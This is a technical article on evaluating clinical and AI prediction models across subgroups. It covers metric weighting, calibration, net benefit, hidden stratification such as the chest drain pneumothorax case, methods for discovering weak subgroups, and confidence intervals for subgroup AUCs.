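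A threshold of −0.5 for group B would give both groups the same sensitivity and specificity. Whether this would be an improvement depends on the base rates. If half of the people in each group are positive, then with a threshold of 0.5 for both groups, the model flags people in group A at a risk of 32% or more, but people in group B only at 75% or more. That difference is hard to justify if errors do the same harm in both groups.

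But if the base rate is 50% in group A and 14% in group B, a score of 0.5 means a 32% risk in both. The shared threshold then leads to the same decision for people with equal risk. The model still misses a far larger share of positives in group B than in group A, because more of them had a low predicted risk. Lowering the threshold for group B would find more of them, but it would also mean treating people in group B at risks too low for treatment in group A.

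*CardioMeta* (2026) gives a milder real example, from a model that predicts diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. The AUC, averaged over the three diseases, was 0.847 for people aged 18 to 44 and 0.829 for those aged 65 and over, a difference of 0.018. The model missed 26.8% of cardiovascular disease cases in the younger group and 32.6% in the older one. The comparison is imperfect, since the AUC covers three diseases and the miss rate only one. Still, someone who saw only the AUCs would not have expected the miss rate to be about a fifth higher in the older group.

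Looking at only one kind of error can be just as misleading. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) compared methods for making predictions of death in hospital fairer. Reweighting the training data brought the share of survivors wrongly flagged close to zero across ethnicity, gender and insurance groups. But median sensitivity in the ethnic groups was only about 0.15 to 0.45, compared with roughly 0.70 to 0.96 for the original model and the other methods. The reweighted model had few false alarms because it flagged few patients.

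The gap between groups can also mislead when used as a score, because a developer can close it by making the model worse for the group it serves best. THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* warns that this often happens in healthcare. Evaluators should therefore report each group's sensitivity and specificity as well as the differences between groups.

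### How each score weights the subgroups

An overall sensitivity or accuracy can be close to one group's result and far from another's, depending on how much weight the score gives each group. The table also includes the Brier score and F1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative), and lower is better. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. It equals twice the number of correctly flagged cases, divided by the number of flagged cases plus the number of positives.

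| Score | Weight of a subgroup in the overall score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, Brier score | Its share of all cases |
| Sensitivity | Its share of positives |
| Specificity | Its share of negatives |
| Positive predictive value | Its share of flagged cases |
| F1 | Its share of the sum of flagged cases and positives |
| AUC | No such weight, because the AUC is not an average of subgroup AUCs |

The overall AUC is conclusive for every subgroup in one case, when it equals 1. Chang and colleagues note that all the within-group and between-group AUCs must then be 1 as well.

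Each group's weight in overall sensitivity and specificity depends on its base rate as well as its size. Suppose groups A and B from the threshold example, with sensitivities of 90% and 62%, are equally large. If the base rate is 20% in A and 5% in B, group A supplies four fifths of the positives and overall sensitivity is about 85%. If the base rates are swapped, overall sensitivity is about 68%. A figure of 85% would reassure most readers, but the model still misses 38% of the positives in group B, which is half of the population.

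With positive predictive value and F1, the subgroup weights depend on how many cases the model flags in each subgroup, which can make comparisons between models misleading. In the invented results below, both models assess the same people.

| | Model 1: correct flags | Model 2: correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Group B | 6 of 20 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
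| **Both groups** | **86 of 120 (72%)** | **74 of 140 (53%)** |

Model 2 has the higher positive predictive value in each group but a much lower one overall, because most of its flags are in group B, where a smaller share of flags are correct. This reversal can't happen with accuracy, sensitivity or specificity when both models are tested on the same cases, because the groups are weighted the same way for both. A developer who picks a model by its overall positive predictive value or F1 may be choosing it partly because it flags people in the groups where flags are most often correct.

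### Calibration errors that cancel out

If doctors or patients will use the predicted risks directly, the model needs to be well calibrated. For example, about 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% risk should turn out to be positive.

Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for everyone in a population of two equally large groups, whose true rates are 20% and 40%. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, because 30% of the whole population is positive, but its predictions are ten points too high for one group and ten points too low for the other. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least 35%, they treat nobody, including the group whose true risk is 40%. If the threshold is 25%, they treat everyone, including the group whose true risk is only 20%.

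The cancellation also depends on each group's share of the population. If the group with the 40% rate grows to four fifths of the population, the overall rate rises to 36%, and the model underestimates it by six percentage points.

The expected calibration error is a common summary of calibration. Evaluators sort the predictions into bands, take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed rate in each band, and average these differences, weighting each band by its number of cases. In this example, the error is 0 overall and 0.10 in each group. If the bands are the same for everyone, the overall error can't exceed the average of the subgroup errors weighted by group size, but it can be much lower, so a low overall error is weak evidence of good calibration in any subgroup.

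The Brier score does not have this problem, because it squares each error before averaging. For this model it is 0.21, compared with 0.20 for a model that gives each group its true rate, a difference small enough to overlook. Brier scores are also hard to compare between groups, because outcomes are harder to predict when the rate is closer to 50%. The score is 0.17 in the group with the 20% rate and 0.25 in the group with the 40% rate, although the predictions are ten points off in both. Even predicting the true rates would give scores of 0.16 and 0.24. The groups can be compared fairly by how much each one's score exceeds the best score possible with the same information. That excess is 0.01 in both groups.

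Real subgroup errors do not usually cancel this neatly, but a model can still be well calibrated overall and poorly calibrated for some subgroups. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) examined several models that predict death among heart attack patients in the GUSTO data. The models had similar AUCs, of about 0.78 to 0.82, and generally good overall calibration. The researchers then used decision trees to search for subgroups with unusual results and found differences that the overall scores had not shown. In *CardioMeta*, the expected calibration error was 0.020 for people aged 18 to 44 and 0.031 for those aged 65 and over, and it was 0.021 for people with higher incomes and 0.029 for those with lower incomes.

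### When errors cost more in some subgroups

Sensitivity and specificity do not reflect how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Net benefit does, by using the treatment threshold to put both on one scale:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (t / (1 − t)) × (false positives / N)

Here N is the number of cases and t is the lowest risk at which treatment is worthwhile. At the 10% threshold used for ADNEX, t / (1 − t) is one ninth, and the model's results in the first section give a net benefit of 0.443. Giving all the women advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.428. The difference is equivalent to correctly treating about 14 more malignant tumours per 1,000 women, with no increase in unnecessary operations.

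When all subgroups share a threshold, overall net benefit is the average of the subgroup values, weighted by subgroup size. This average assumes that correctly treating a positive case is worth the same in every subgroup. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when this assumption is false, the wrong strategy can have the highest overall net benefit.

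In their example, there are two groups, each with 100,000 people and a disease rate of 50%. A person with untreated disease has a quality of life of 34 on a 100-point scale. Treatment raises this by 60 points for sick people in group 1 and by 45 points in group 2. Unnecessary treatment lowers a healthy person's quality of life by 4 points in group 1 and 3 in group 2. The ratio of benefit to harm is 15 to 1 in both groups, so both have the same best threshold, 6.25%. The model has a specificity of 98% in both groups, but its sensitivity is 90% in group 1 and 98% in group 2. The table compares using the model with treating everyone.

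| | Net benefit: model minus treating everyone | Value of treating a sick person | Change in average quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | −0.0173 | 60 points | −1.04 points |
| Group 2 | +0.0227 | 45 points | +1.02 points |
| **Both groups** | **+0.0027** | | **−0.01 points** |

The model scores higher than treating everyone on net benefit but lower on quality of life. The rankings differ because the model does worse in group 1, where treatment helps sick people more, and net benefit doesn't account for this difference. The final margin is only 0.01 points, so the choice would hardly matter in practice here. Choosing by net benefit would be a more serious mistake if the value of treatment differed more between the groups.

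Such a reversal is impossible if the model does better than the alternative in every subgroup, or worse in every subgroup, provided that treatment helps sick people in all of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore suggest computing net benefit separately in each important subgroup. If the model does better in some subgroups and worse in others, they suggest calculating how unequal the value of treatment would have to be between subgroups to reverse the overall conclusion. For two groups, they call this ratio the K-value. It is the absolute difference in net benefit in group 2 times the number of people in that group, divided by the same product for group 1.

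They applied this to SCORE2, a European model that estimates the ten-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or similar event, at a threshold of 3%. Using the model gave a net benefit 0.00160 lower in men and 0.00345 higher in women than giving everyone cholesterol-lowering treatment. With equal numbers of men and women, using the model was slightly better overall than treating everyone. The K-value was 0.00345 / 0.00160, or about 2.16, so this conclusion would reverse if treatment were more than 2.16 times as likely to prevent an event in men as in women.

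A meta-analysis found that treatment reduced the risk of major events by 28% in men and 15% in women, a ratio of 1.87. The overall conclusion therefore holds, but narrowly. If the reduction in women were 12%, the ratio would be 2.33 and treating everyone would be better. The researchers chose the 3% threshold to produce conflicting results, so the example is not advice about SCORE2. They also think poor calibration may explain the model's loss among men, in which case correcting the predicted risks should remove the conflict.

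Wang, Wang and colleagues report that Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg argued in an earlier paper that evaluators should start with the whole population, because subgroups often contain too few people for firm conclusions. That is a good reason not to change treatment rules because of a small difference in net benefit, but a weaker reason to rely on the overall figure, which depends on the assumption that treatment is worth the same in every subgroup.

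Groups may also differ in the ratio of benefit to harm, and then they need different thresholds. For example, if unnecessary surgery is more dangerous for older patients, a surgeon should require a higher risk of cancer before operating on them. A single overall net benefit at one threshold would misjudge the decisions for at least one age group. Evaluators should compute each group's net benefit from its own cases at its own threshold, then convert the results to a common unit, such as years of life, before adding them. If nobody can agree on the conversion, evaluators can report the missed cases and false alarms in each group and leave the weighing to whoever decides whether to use the model.

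## Deciding which subgroups to test and finding unlabelled ones

There are far more ways to divide a population than evaluators can test. Twenty yes-or-no properties give 40 subgroups defined by one property, 760 defined by two and 9,120 defined by three. It makes sense to start with subgroups that people can name in advance, then search the data for others.

### Subgroups to name in advance

The first subgroups to test are those whose share will be different at deployment. Suppose a company tests a customer service assistant on questions that are 5% Spanish and 95% English, but 30% of its customers write in Spanish. If the assistant is ten points less accurate in Spanish, its accuracy at deployment will be 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points lower than in the test. The same gap in a language whose share rises from 1% to 2% would lower accuracy by only 0.1 points. Evaluators don't know the gaps before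 they test, but rough guesses are enough to decide which subgroups to test first.

Other subgroups are worth testing because errors in them do the most harm. The assistant may rarely receive questions about drug doses, but a wrong answer to one could injure somebody. If these questions make up 1% of the total, getting all of them wrong would lower overall accuracy by only one percentage point, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well the assistant answers them.

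For language models, task, language and input length are good ways to define subgroups, because test sets often differ from real use in all three.

| Property | Possible subgroups | Why the test mix may be different |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answering questions, summarising, writing code | Developers decide how many test questions each task gets, but users bring whatever they need done |
| Language | English, Spanish, Swahili | Test questions may be mostly in English |
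| Input length | Under 1 page, 1 to 20 pages, over 20 pages | Short questions are cheaper to write and check than long documents |
| Consequence of an error | Drafts that a person will check, actions that nobody can undo | Tests may contain few irreversible actions |

Combinations can matter too. A model that copes with long English documents and short Spanish ones may still fail on long Spanish ones.

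In medicine, reporting guidelines also ask for subgroup results. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out a checklist of 27 items for studies that develop or evaluate a clinical prediction model. Item 23a asks for performance estimates with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups (eg, sociodemographic)". Several other items concern subgroups as well:

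- Researchers should describe known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups (item 3c).
- They should state whether data preparation and the assessment of outcomes were consistent across these groups (items 7 and 8a).
- They should describe whether and how they measured differences between hospitals, countries or similar clusters, and report the results if they did (items 12d and 23b).
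- They should report differences in patient characteristics across key demographic groups (item 20b) and explain any methods they used to make the model fairer (item 14).

The checklist lets researchers decide which subgroups are "key", so a study could satisfy item 23a with results for age and sex alone. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist covers reporting and does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. Their separate checklist for abstracts includes performance with confidence intervals but doesn't mention subgroups, so people who read only the abstract may not see anything beyond the overall score.

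*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises separate tests for relevant medical characteristics, patient demographics, ethnicities and scanning equipment. These tests are possible only if the dataset records these properties.

Many developers don't publish even the basic results. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States. Fewer than 19% came with information on age subgroups, fewer than 4% with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 1% with information on socioeconomic factors.

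### Hidden stratification and the chest drain case

Even a developer who follows all this advice may miss the subgroup that matters most, because nobody recorded it. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It occurs when a model performs differently on subgroups that the dataset does not label. Medical datasets usually have coarse labels. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge.

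The study, a 2020 conference paper, tried three ways of finding such subgroups. One is schema completion, in which experts write a fuller list of subclasses in advance and use it to label the test set. This lets a profession agree on what everyone should report, but it can't reveal a subclass the experts left out, and labelling every possible subclass is impractical.

The researchers applied it to a model that finds hip fractures on X-rays. The model's AUC was 0.994. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by location and appearance.

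| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
| Pertrochanteric (just below the neck of the thigh bone) | 319 | 99.7% |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 91.1% |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% |

These figures imply that the model missed about 12 fractures. About seven were cervical and about four were subtle, although some may have been both. Subtle fractures made up only 6% of all fractures but about a third of the misses, and they are the ones a doctor is most likely to need help with.

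A second dataset, MURA, contains X-rays of arms and hands labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. A radiologist reviewed the images and found that only 60% of those with joint disease were labelled "abnormal". The low AUC may therefore partly reflect labelling errors, since a model loses credit when it correctly calls a mislabelled image abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this gap is unlikely to matter to patients, because the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

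The most serious finding came from error auditing, in which an expert looks for patterns in a model's mistakes. The audited model was trained on X-rays from CXR14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and detected pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around a lung and can make the lung collapse. A radiologist noticed that many of the cases the model missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let the air out. The researchers then labelled the test set for drains and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one.

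| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

A drain is a treatment for pneumothorax, so a patient who has one has already been diagnosed. A hospital would want the model to find untreated cases, because they can be fatal and treated ones are usually harmless. The overall AUC of 0.87 is too optimistic for untreated cases. The model had probably learned to recognise both drains and the condition.

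However, an auditor has to notice the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that audits are likely to miss rare subgroups in which a model often fails, because only a few examples from these subgroups will appear among its mistakes.

One remedy is to exclude all images with drains. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* did this, and its systems still reached AUCs above 0.94. The datasets differ, so the result doesn't measure how much drains distorted the earlier model, but it suggests that untreated cases are not inherently too hard to detect.

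### What the three AUCs imply about the negatives

The three AUCs are harder to reconcile than they look. Suppose each subgroup's AUC compares its positives with all the negatives in the test set. The overall AUC would then be the average of the two, weighted by their shares of the positives:

0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.906

The reported figure is 0.87, and rounding can't explain the difference, so the three AUCs can't all come from the same cases and the same full set of negatives.

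The researchers probably also divided the negatives by whether they had a drain, and compared patients with drains who had a pneumothorax to patients with drains who didn't. They write that a radiologist provided drain labels "for each element of the test set", which would have made this possible. The overall AUC would then also include pairs in which only one patient had a drain. It could be low because patients with a drain but no pneumothorax often scored higher than patients with an untreated pneumothorax.

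This explanation requires many of the negatives to have drains. If a drain raises the score, a positive with a drain should outrank a negative without one at least as often as it outranks a negative with one, so the AUC for that between-group comparison would be at least 0.94. An overall AUC of 0.87 is then possible only if at least 16% of the negatives had drains, even with the most favourable rounding. The 2019 paper doesn't report this share. The overall figure may instead have come from a slightly different set of images or labels.

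Either way, the model did much worse on untreated patients. But a hospital could not estimate its own AUC from these figures without knowing which negatives went into each one. Evaluators should state which negatives they used whenever they report an AUC for a subgroup of positives.

### Discovery by clustering

The third method in the 2019 study was to cluster the positive test images by the features the model had computed. The researchers tried two to five clusters and looked for a pair with very different error rates. The table shows how common each known subclass was in the clusters they selected.

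| Subclass | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share of all positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Abnormal limb with hardware | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Abnormal limb with joint disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

Clustering separated images with and without drains fairly well, and a doctor looking through the two clusters would probably have noticed the difference. It failed on the limb X-rays, where each subclass was about equally common in both clusters.

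Newer methods follow the same idea but use more information. Bissoto and colleagues tested a simplified version of one called Domino on 223,228 chest X-rays, using a model that detects an enlarged heart. It works as follows:

1. CLIP, a general model that learned from images and their captions, converts each X-ray into a list of numbers that describe its appearance. A standard statistical technique then shortens the list.
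2. The model under test gives each X-ray a predicted probability of an enlarged heart.
3. Software sorts 22,263 validation images into 15 clusters with similar appearance and similar predictions.
4. It assigns each of 22,281 separate test images to the cluster that fits best.
5. The researchers compute the model's performance in each cluster and check which recorded properties, such as age or the position of the patient, are unusually common there.

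For steps 3 and 4, the software measures how well an image fits cluster j by

share of images in j × P(appearance | j) × P(prediction | j)^γ

The number γ controls how much the predictions count relative to appearance. The original Domino also uses the true labels. Bissoto and colleagues left them out so that their version can assign new patients to clusters before anyone knows the diagnosis.

The discovered clusters differed much more than the 17 subgroups that the researchers defined by recorded properties.

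| | Recorded subgroups | Discovered clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| AUC | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Base rate | 10% to 24% | 8% to 61% |

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that clustering finds weaknesses that ordinary subgroup analysis misses, but the worst cluster is weak evidence for this. It had the lowest accuracy (0.61) and AUC (0.67), and it differed from the other clusters mainly in that the model had given its images high probabilities. Because the method uses predictions to form clusters, it can group flagged images together. The cluster's sensitivity of 0.98 and specificity of 0.02 are close to the 1 and 0 that any cluster containing only flagged images would have, however good the model is.

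The accuracy of such a cluster is the share of its flags that are correct, which is about 61% here. The overall accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that roughly 58% of all the model's flags were correct, so those in the "worst" cluster were about as reliable as the model's flags overall. The cluster's low AUC is probably due at least partly to its narrow range of scores, which gives the model less to rank cases by.

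The same team's earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, reports an even more extreme case. The method found a cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant skin lesions on which the model's accuracy was only 5%, so the model must have flagged nearly all of them as malignant. The researchers had set γ to 50 for these images, so predictions strongly influenced the clusters.

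Other clusters are harder to dismiss, such as one where pacemakers were common. The model's accuracy there was 0.76, compared with 0.87 overall. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on this cluster and tested it on images with separate pacemaker labels. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on the pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This suggests the cluster captured something real, but the labels covered only 200 test images, so the gain could be due to chance.

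### Describing a discovered cluster

A cluster is much more useful if people can say what its members share, because they can then estimate how common such cases will be at deployment and collect more of them. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticises Domino and similar methods because their subgroups are regions in a space of computed features and may not correspond to any concept people recognise.

Several of the X-ray clusters had no clear description. Two clusters with similar recorded properties differed by six points in accuracy. In another, men and patients with a high body mass index were unusually common, and sensitivity was only 0.10. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors could review such patients by hand. But sensitivity was 0.48 among all men and 0.47 among all morbidly obese patients, about the same as in the whole test set. Neither property alone explains the failure, so selecting patients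 by either one would send many to manual review unnecessarily.

The description also depends on the model used. When the researchers replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images, the performance gaps were similar but the clusters were different. Four of the 15 clusters were associated with lung disease, whereas none had been with CLIP.

If developers already suspect which property matters, they can predict it from the images instead. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to infer missing properties such as age group and image quality, and used a small labelled set to correct the predicted probabilities. They then used the inferred subgroups to train diagnostic models with five existing methods on three datasets. Accuracy in the worst group rose by 1 to 18 points in 14 of the 15 combinations. However, average performance across the diagnostic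 classes fell in four of them, by as much as 8.5 points.

Errors in inferred labels also make subgroups look more alike. Suppose a model finds 90% of pneumothorax cases with drains and 60% of those without. If a fifth of the cases that the software labels "no drain" actually have one, the measured sensitivity for that group will be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%.

### Discovery with decision trees

Decision trees avoid the problem of description, because they define each subgroup by recorded properties, such as "over 60 and a smoker". They can't find a subgroup whose defining property nobody recorded, but they can find combinations that nobody thought to test. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, developed one that works with the AUC:

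1. Start with all cases in one group.
2. For every property and every possible cut-off, such as age 60, divide the cases into two parts and compute the within-group AUC in each.
3. Keep the division with the largest value of s = (AUC₁ − AUC₂)² / V, where V is the estimated variance of the difference between the two AUCs.
4. Repeat the process inside each part until the parts are too small to divide. This gives a large tree, in which many divisions are due to chance.
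5. Remove the branches with the lowest average s one at a time, which gives a series of smaller trees.
6. To choose a size, build trees on most of the data and compute s on the rest. Pick the size with the highest total s after subtracting a fixed penalty for each division.

The default penalty is 4. If two subgroups have the same true AUC and the evaluator chose them in advance, s exceeds 4 only about 5% of the time. But the largest of hundreds of s values will exceed 4 much more often, so step 6 uses cases that were not used to choose the divisions.

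Zhang and colleagues tested this method in simulations of 1,000 cases each, using squared error instead of the AUC. In one setting, the model performed equally well everywhere, so any subgroup the method found was false. Another setting had four true subgroups.

| Penalty | Found a false subgroup when there were none | Found exactly the four true subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 6.2% |
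| 4 | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| 6.9 | 1.7% | 0.4% |

A high penalty prevents most false discoveries but also makes the method miss most of the true structure. The method did much better when there was only one true division, which it found exactly in 95.7% of simulations with a penalty of 4.

This makes negative results hard to interpret. The researchers applied the method to a model that predicts lung cancer, using data on 48,909 people from a screening trial. They ran it 1,000 times with different random splits for step 6, and in 70% of the runs it found no subgroups. They conclude that the model's AUC of 0.68 does not vary substantially between subgroups. That may be right, but the simulations show that the method can also miss real differences. A search that finds nothing is therefore not a reason to skip the subgroups that evaluators could name in advance.

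### Low scores from models that are not at fault

Each split in a tree also leaves fewer cases in each subgroup. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using everyone's data to compute a "local AUC" for each person, giving more weight to pairs of people who resemble that person. The weight is (1 − d)¹⁵, where d is the average difference between two people across all recorded properties, on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.21, and one of 0.3 gives less than 0.005. The method, called LOCATOR, then learns to predict local AUC from a person's characteristics and divides new people into a half with high predicted local AUC and a half with low.

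In one simulation, Ren and colleagues tested a model with an overall AUC of 0.81. By design, the relationship between the predictor and the outcome was the same for everyone, so the model was not wrong for any subgroup. LOCATOR still found two halves with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.69. The half with the lower AUC consisted of people with middling values of the predictor, where positives and negatives overlap.

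A subgroup can therefore have a low AUC because its members are hard to tell apart with the available information. Ren and colleagues suggest comparing the observed AUC with the AUC the model would have if all its predicted risks were correct. If the two are close, refitting the model on the same data is unlikely to help, and doctors may need another test or measurement. If the observed AUC is much lower, the predicted risks for that subgroup are probably wrong.

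This distinction matters more for repairing a model than for estimating its performance. If hard cases are more common at deployment, the score will fall regardless of why they are hard.

### Testing discovery methods without true subgroups

It is hard to tell whether a discovery method works, because nobody has a list of the true subgroups in real data. *HiBug2* (2025) states that "error slices have no ground truths" and that there is no standard way to evaluate these methods. It also found that correcting a model on one discovered subgroup improved performance on overlapping subgroups, so a long list of discoveries may come from only a few underlying faults.

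Researchers often get around this by planting subgroups themselves. Bissoto and colleagues added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to chest X-rays. Each mark appeared on 80% of positive training images and 20% of negative ones, so the model learned to rely on both marks. The clustering method had no information about the marks, but it separated the images with no mark, lines only, the tag only and both, and revealed the differences in accuracy between these groups. This shows that the method can work, but the researchers had chosen marks with a strong effect, and real differences may be much subtler.

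The public collection dcbench has 886 test settings with known subgroups. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used it to compare four methods for finding subgroups. Its own new method identified members of the known subgroups most precisely, usually followed by Domino. But those subgroups come from photographs of faces and everyday objects, so the ranking may not hold for medical images or text.

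The choice of measure affects such rankings too. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores a method by how many members of each discovered subgroup come from the same known subgroup. The paper acknowledges that this can favour many small subgroups over a few large ones, but argues that a small, uniform subgroup is easier to diagnose and repair. Small subgroups are less useful for estimating performance at deployment, though, because their scores are less certain.

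Another check is to compare discovered subgroups with random ones. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, clustered X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail. They also divided the images into random groups with the same numbers of positives and negatives as the clusters. AUCs varied between the random groups by chance, but they varied more between the clusters, in some cases by nearly twice as much.

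This is good evidence that the clusters contain more than noise, but it doesn't show what causes the differences. The test images came from four collections in different hospitals, so the clusters may partly reflect which hospital each image came from. In that case, hospital would be a simpler subgroup to report.

### Confirming a discovery on fresh data

The main danger of searching for weak subgroups is mistaking noise for a real difference. Suppose a model is 90% accurate in every subgroup, and an evaluator tests 200 separate subgroups of 100 cases each. By chance alone, the model will typically score about 81% in the worst of them. An evaluator who reported only that subgroup would seem to have found a serious weakness, but the model's expected accuracy on another 100 cases from the same subgroup would be 90%.

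The remedy is to set aside part of the data before searching for subgroups. The evaluator searches the rest and writes down an exact definition of each promising subgroup, such as "pneumothorax without a chest drain" or a fixed rule for assigning cases to a cluster. The evaluator computes each subgroup's score on the reserved cases only after writing its definition. If the definition changes after that, the new version has to be tested on new data.

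Zhang and colleagues recommend the same separation for their trees, because scores from the data used to build a tree are likely to be biased. Bissoto and colleagues formed their clusters on one set of images and measured performance on another, so the clusters could not adapt to chance errors in the test set. But picking the worst of 15 clusters by their test scores can still select one that scored badly partly by chance, so a hospital should check that cluster again before acting on it.

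Data from another source are a harder test. Ren and colleagues used a United States health survey to develop LOCATOR's division of people. They predicted death from cardiovascular disease with PREVENT, the heart disease equation from earlier sections. In the part of the survey they set aside, the AUC was 0.88 in the high half and either 0.73 or 0.78 in the low half (they give both figures). When they applied the same division to 355,122 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, the AUC was 0.761 in the high half and 0.708 in the low half.

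The difference was in the same direction but about half as large or less. Part of the original gap may have been due to chance, since the high half of the survey's test set included only 37 deaths. But the British participants also differ from the Americans, and the real gap may be smaller among them. A finding that holds up on reserved data from the same source but not elsewhere may still be real for the first population. The most relevant fresh data for estimating performance at deployment come from the population where people will use the model.

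A randomly reserved set of cases may contain too few from a rare subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 2% of the population, 1,000 fresh cases will include only about 20 from it, and even fewer will be positive. Once a subgroup is clearly defined, evaluators can look for its members directly. A hospital could confirm the chest drain finding by collecting X-rays of patients whose pneumothorax had not yet been treated, and of similar patients who turned out not to have one.

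## Measuring small subgroups and interpreting their differences

Suppose a hospital tests its model on 40 patients with an untreated pneumothorax, then on another 40. The two AUCs will differ, even if the model and the kind of patient stay the same. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. An estimate usually falls within about two standard errors of the true value, so evaluators often report a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

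The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n cases is √(a(1 − a)/n). At 90% accuracy, it is 0.3 percentage points for 10,000 cases. For a subgroup of 100 cases it is 3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 96%.

### The standard error of a subgroup's AUC

The AUC is usually less certain than accuracy on the same cases, because its precision depends mainly on the size of the scarcer class. A subgroup with 40 positives and 400 negatives has 16,000 positive-negative pairs, but these are far from independent, because each positive appears in 400 of them. A single positive with an unusual score can move the AUC by up to 2.5 points, compared with up to 0.25 points for a single negative.

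Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula that takes this overlap between pairs into account. For an AUC of θ, with P positives and N negatives, it is

SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (P × N)

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative. Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. Both depend on the distribution of scores, but Hanley and McNeil suggest an approximation that needs only the AUC:

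Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ)

For an AUC of 0.77 with 40 positives and 400 negatives, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Q₁ = 0.77 / 1.23 = 0.626, Q₂ = 1.1858 / 1.77 = 0.670, and θ² = 0.593.
2. The three terms in the numerator are 0.18, 39 × 0.0331 = 1.29, and 399 × 0.0770 = 30.74. They add up to 32.21.
3. Dividing by 16,000 gives 0.00201, and the square root is 0.045.
4. The 95% interval is 0.77 ± 1.96 × 0.045, or about 0.68 to 0.86.

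The model might therefore be mediocre or good in this subgroup. An accuracy of 77% on the same 440 cases would have a standard error of only 0.020. The next table shows how the interval changes with the number of cases.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | 95% interval for an AUC of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 0.088 | 0.60 to 0.94 |
| 40 | 400 | 0.045 | 0.68 to 0.86 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 0.044 | 0.68 to 0.86 |
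| 80 | 400 | 0.032 | 0.71 to 0.83 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.017 | 0.74 to 0.80 |

Adding 3,600 negatives barely narrows the interval, while adding 40 positives narrows it by more than a quarter. An evaluator who can label more cases should therefore look for ones from the scarcer class.

Differences between subgroups are even less certain. If two subgroups have no people in common, the squared standard error of the difference is the sum of their squared standard errors. For two subgroups with 40 positives and 400 negatives each, the standard error of the difference is 0.063, so a gap of 0.12 could still be due to chance.

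Hanley and McNeil also calculated how many cases a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.75 and 0.80, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs 565 positives and 565 negatives. To detect a difference between 0.80 and 0.90, each group needs 110 of each. These numbers assume that the two AUCs come from separate cases, as they do for subgroups that don't overlap. Comparing two models on the same cases usually takes fewer cases.

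### When to use DeLong's method or the bootstrap

The Hanley–McNeil formula needs only the AUC and the numbers of positives and negatives, which makes it useful for planning a study or checking a published result. However, it relies on an assumption about how scores are distributed, which matters most when one class is much larger than the other. The formula gives a standard error of 0.032 for 400 positives and 40 negatives, but 0.045 for 40 positives and 400 negatives. If the scores of both classes followed bell curves of equal width, the correct standard error would be about 0.038 in both cases.

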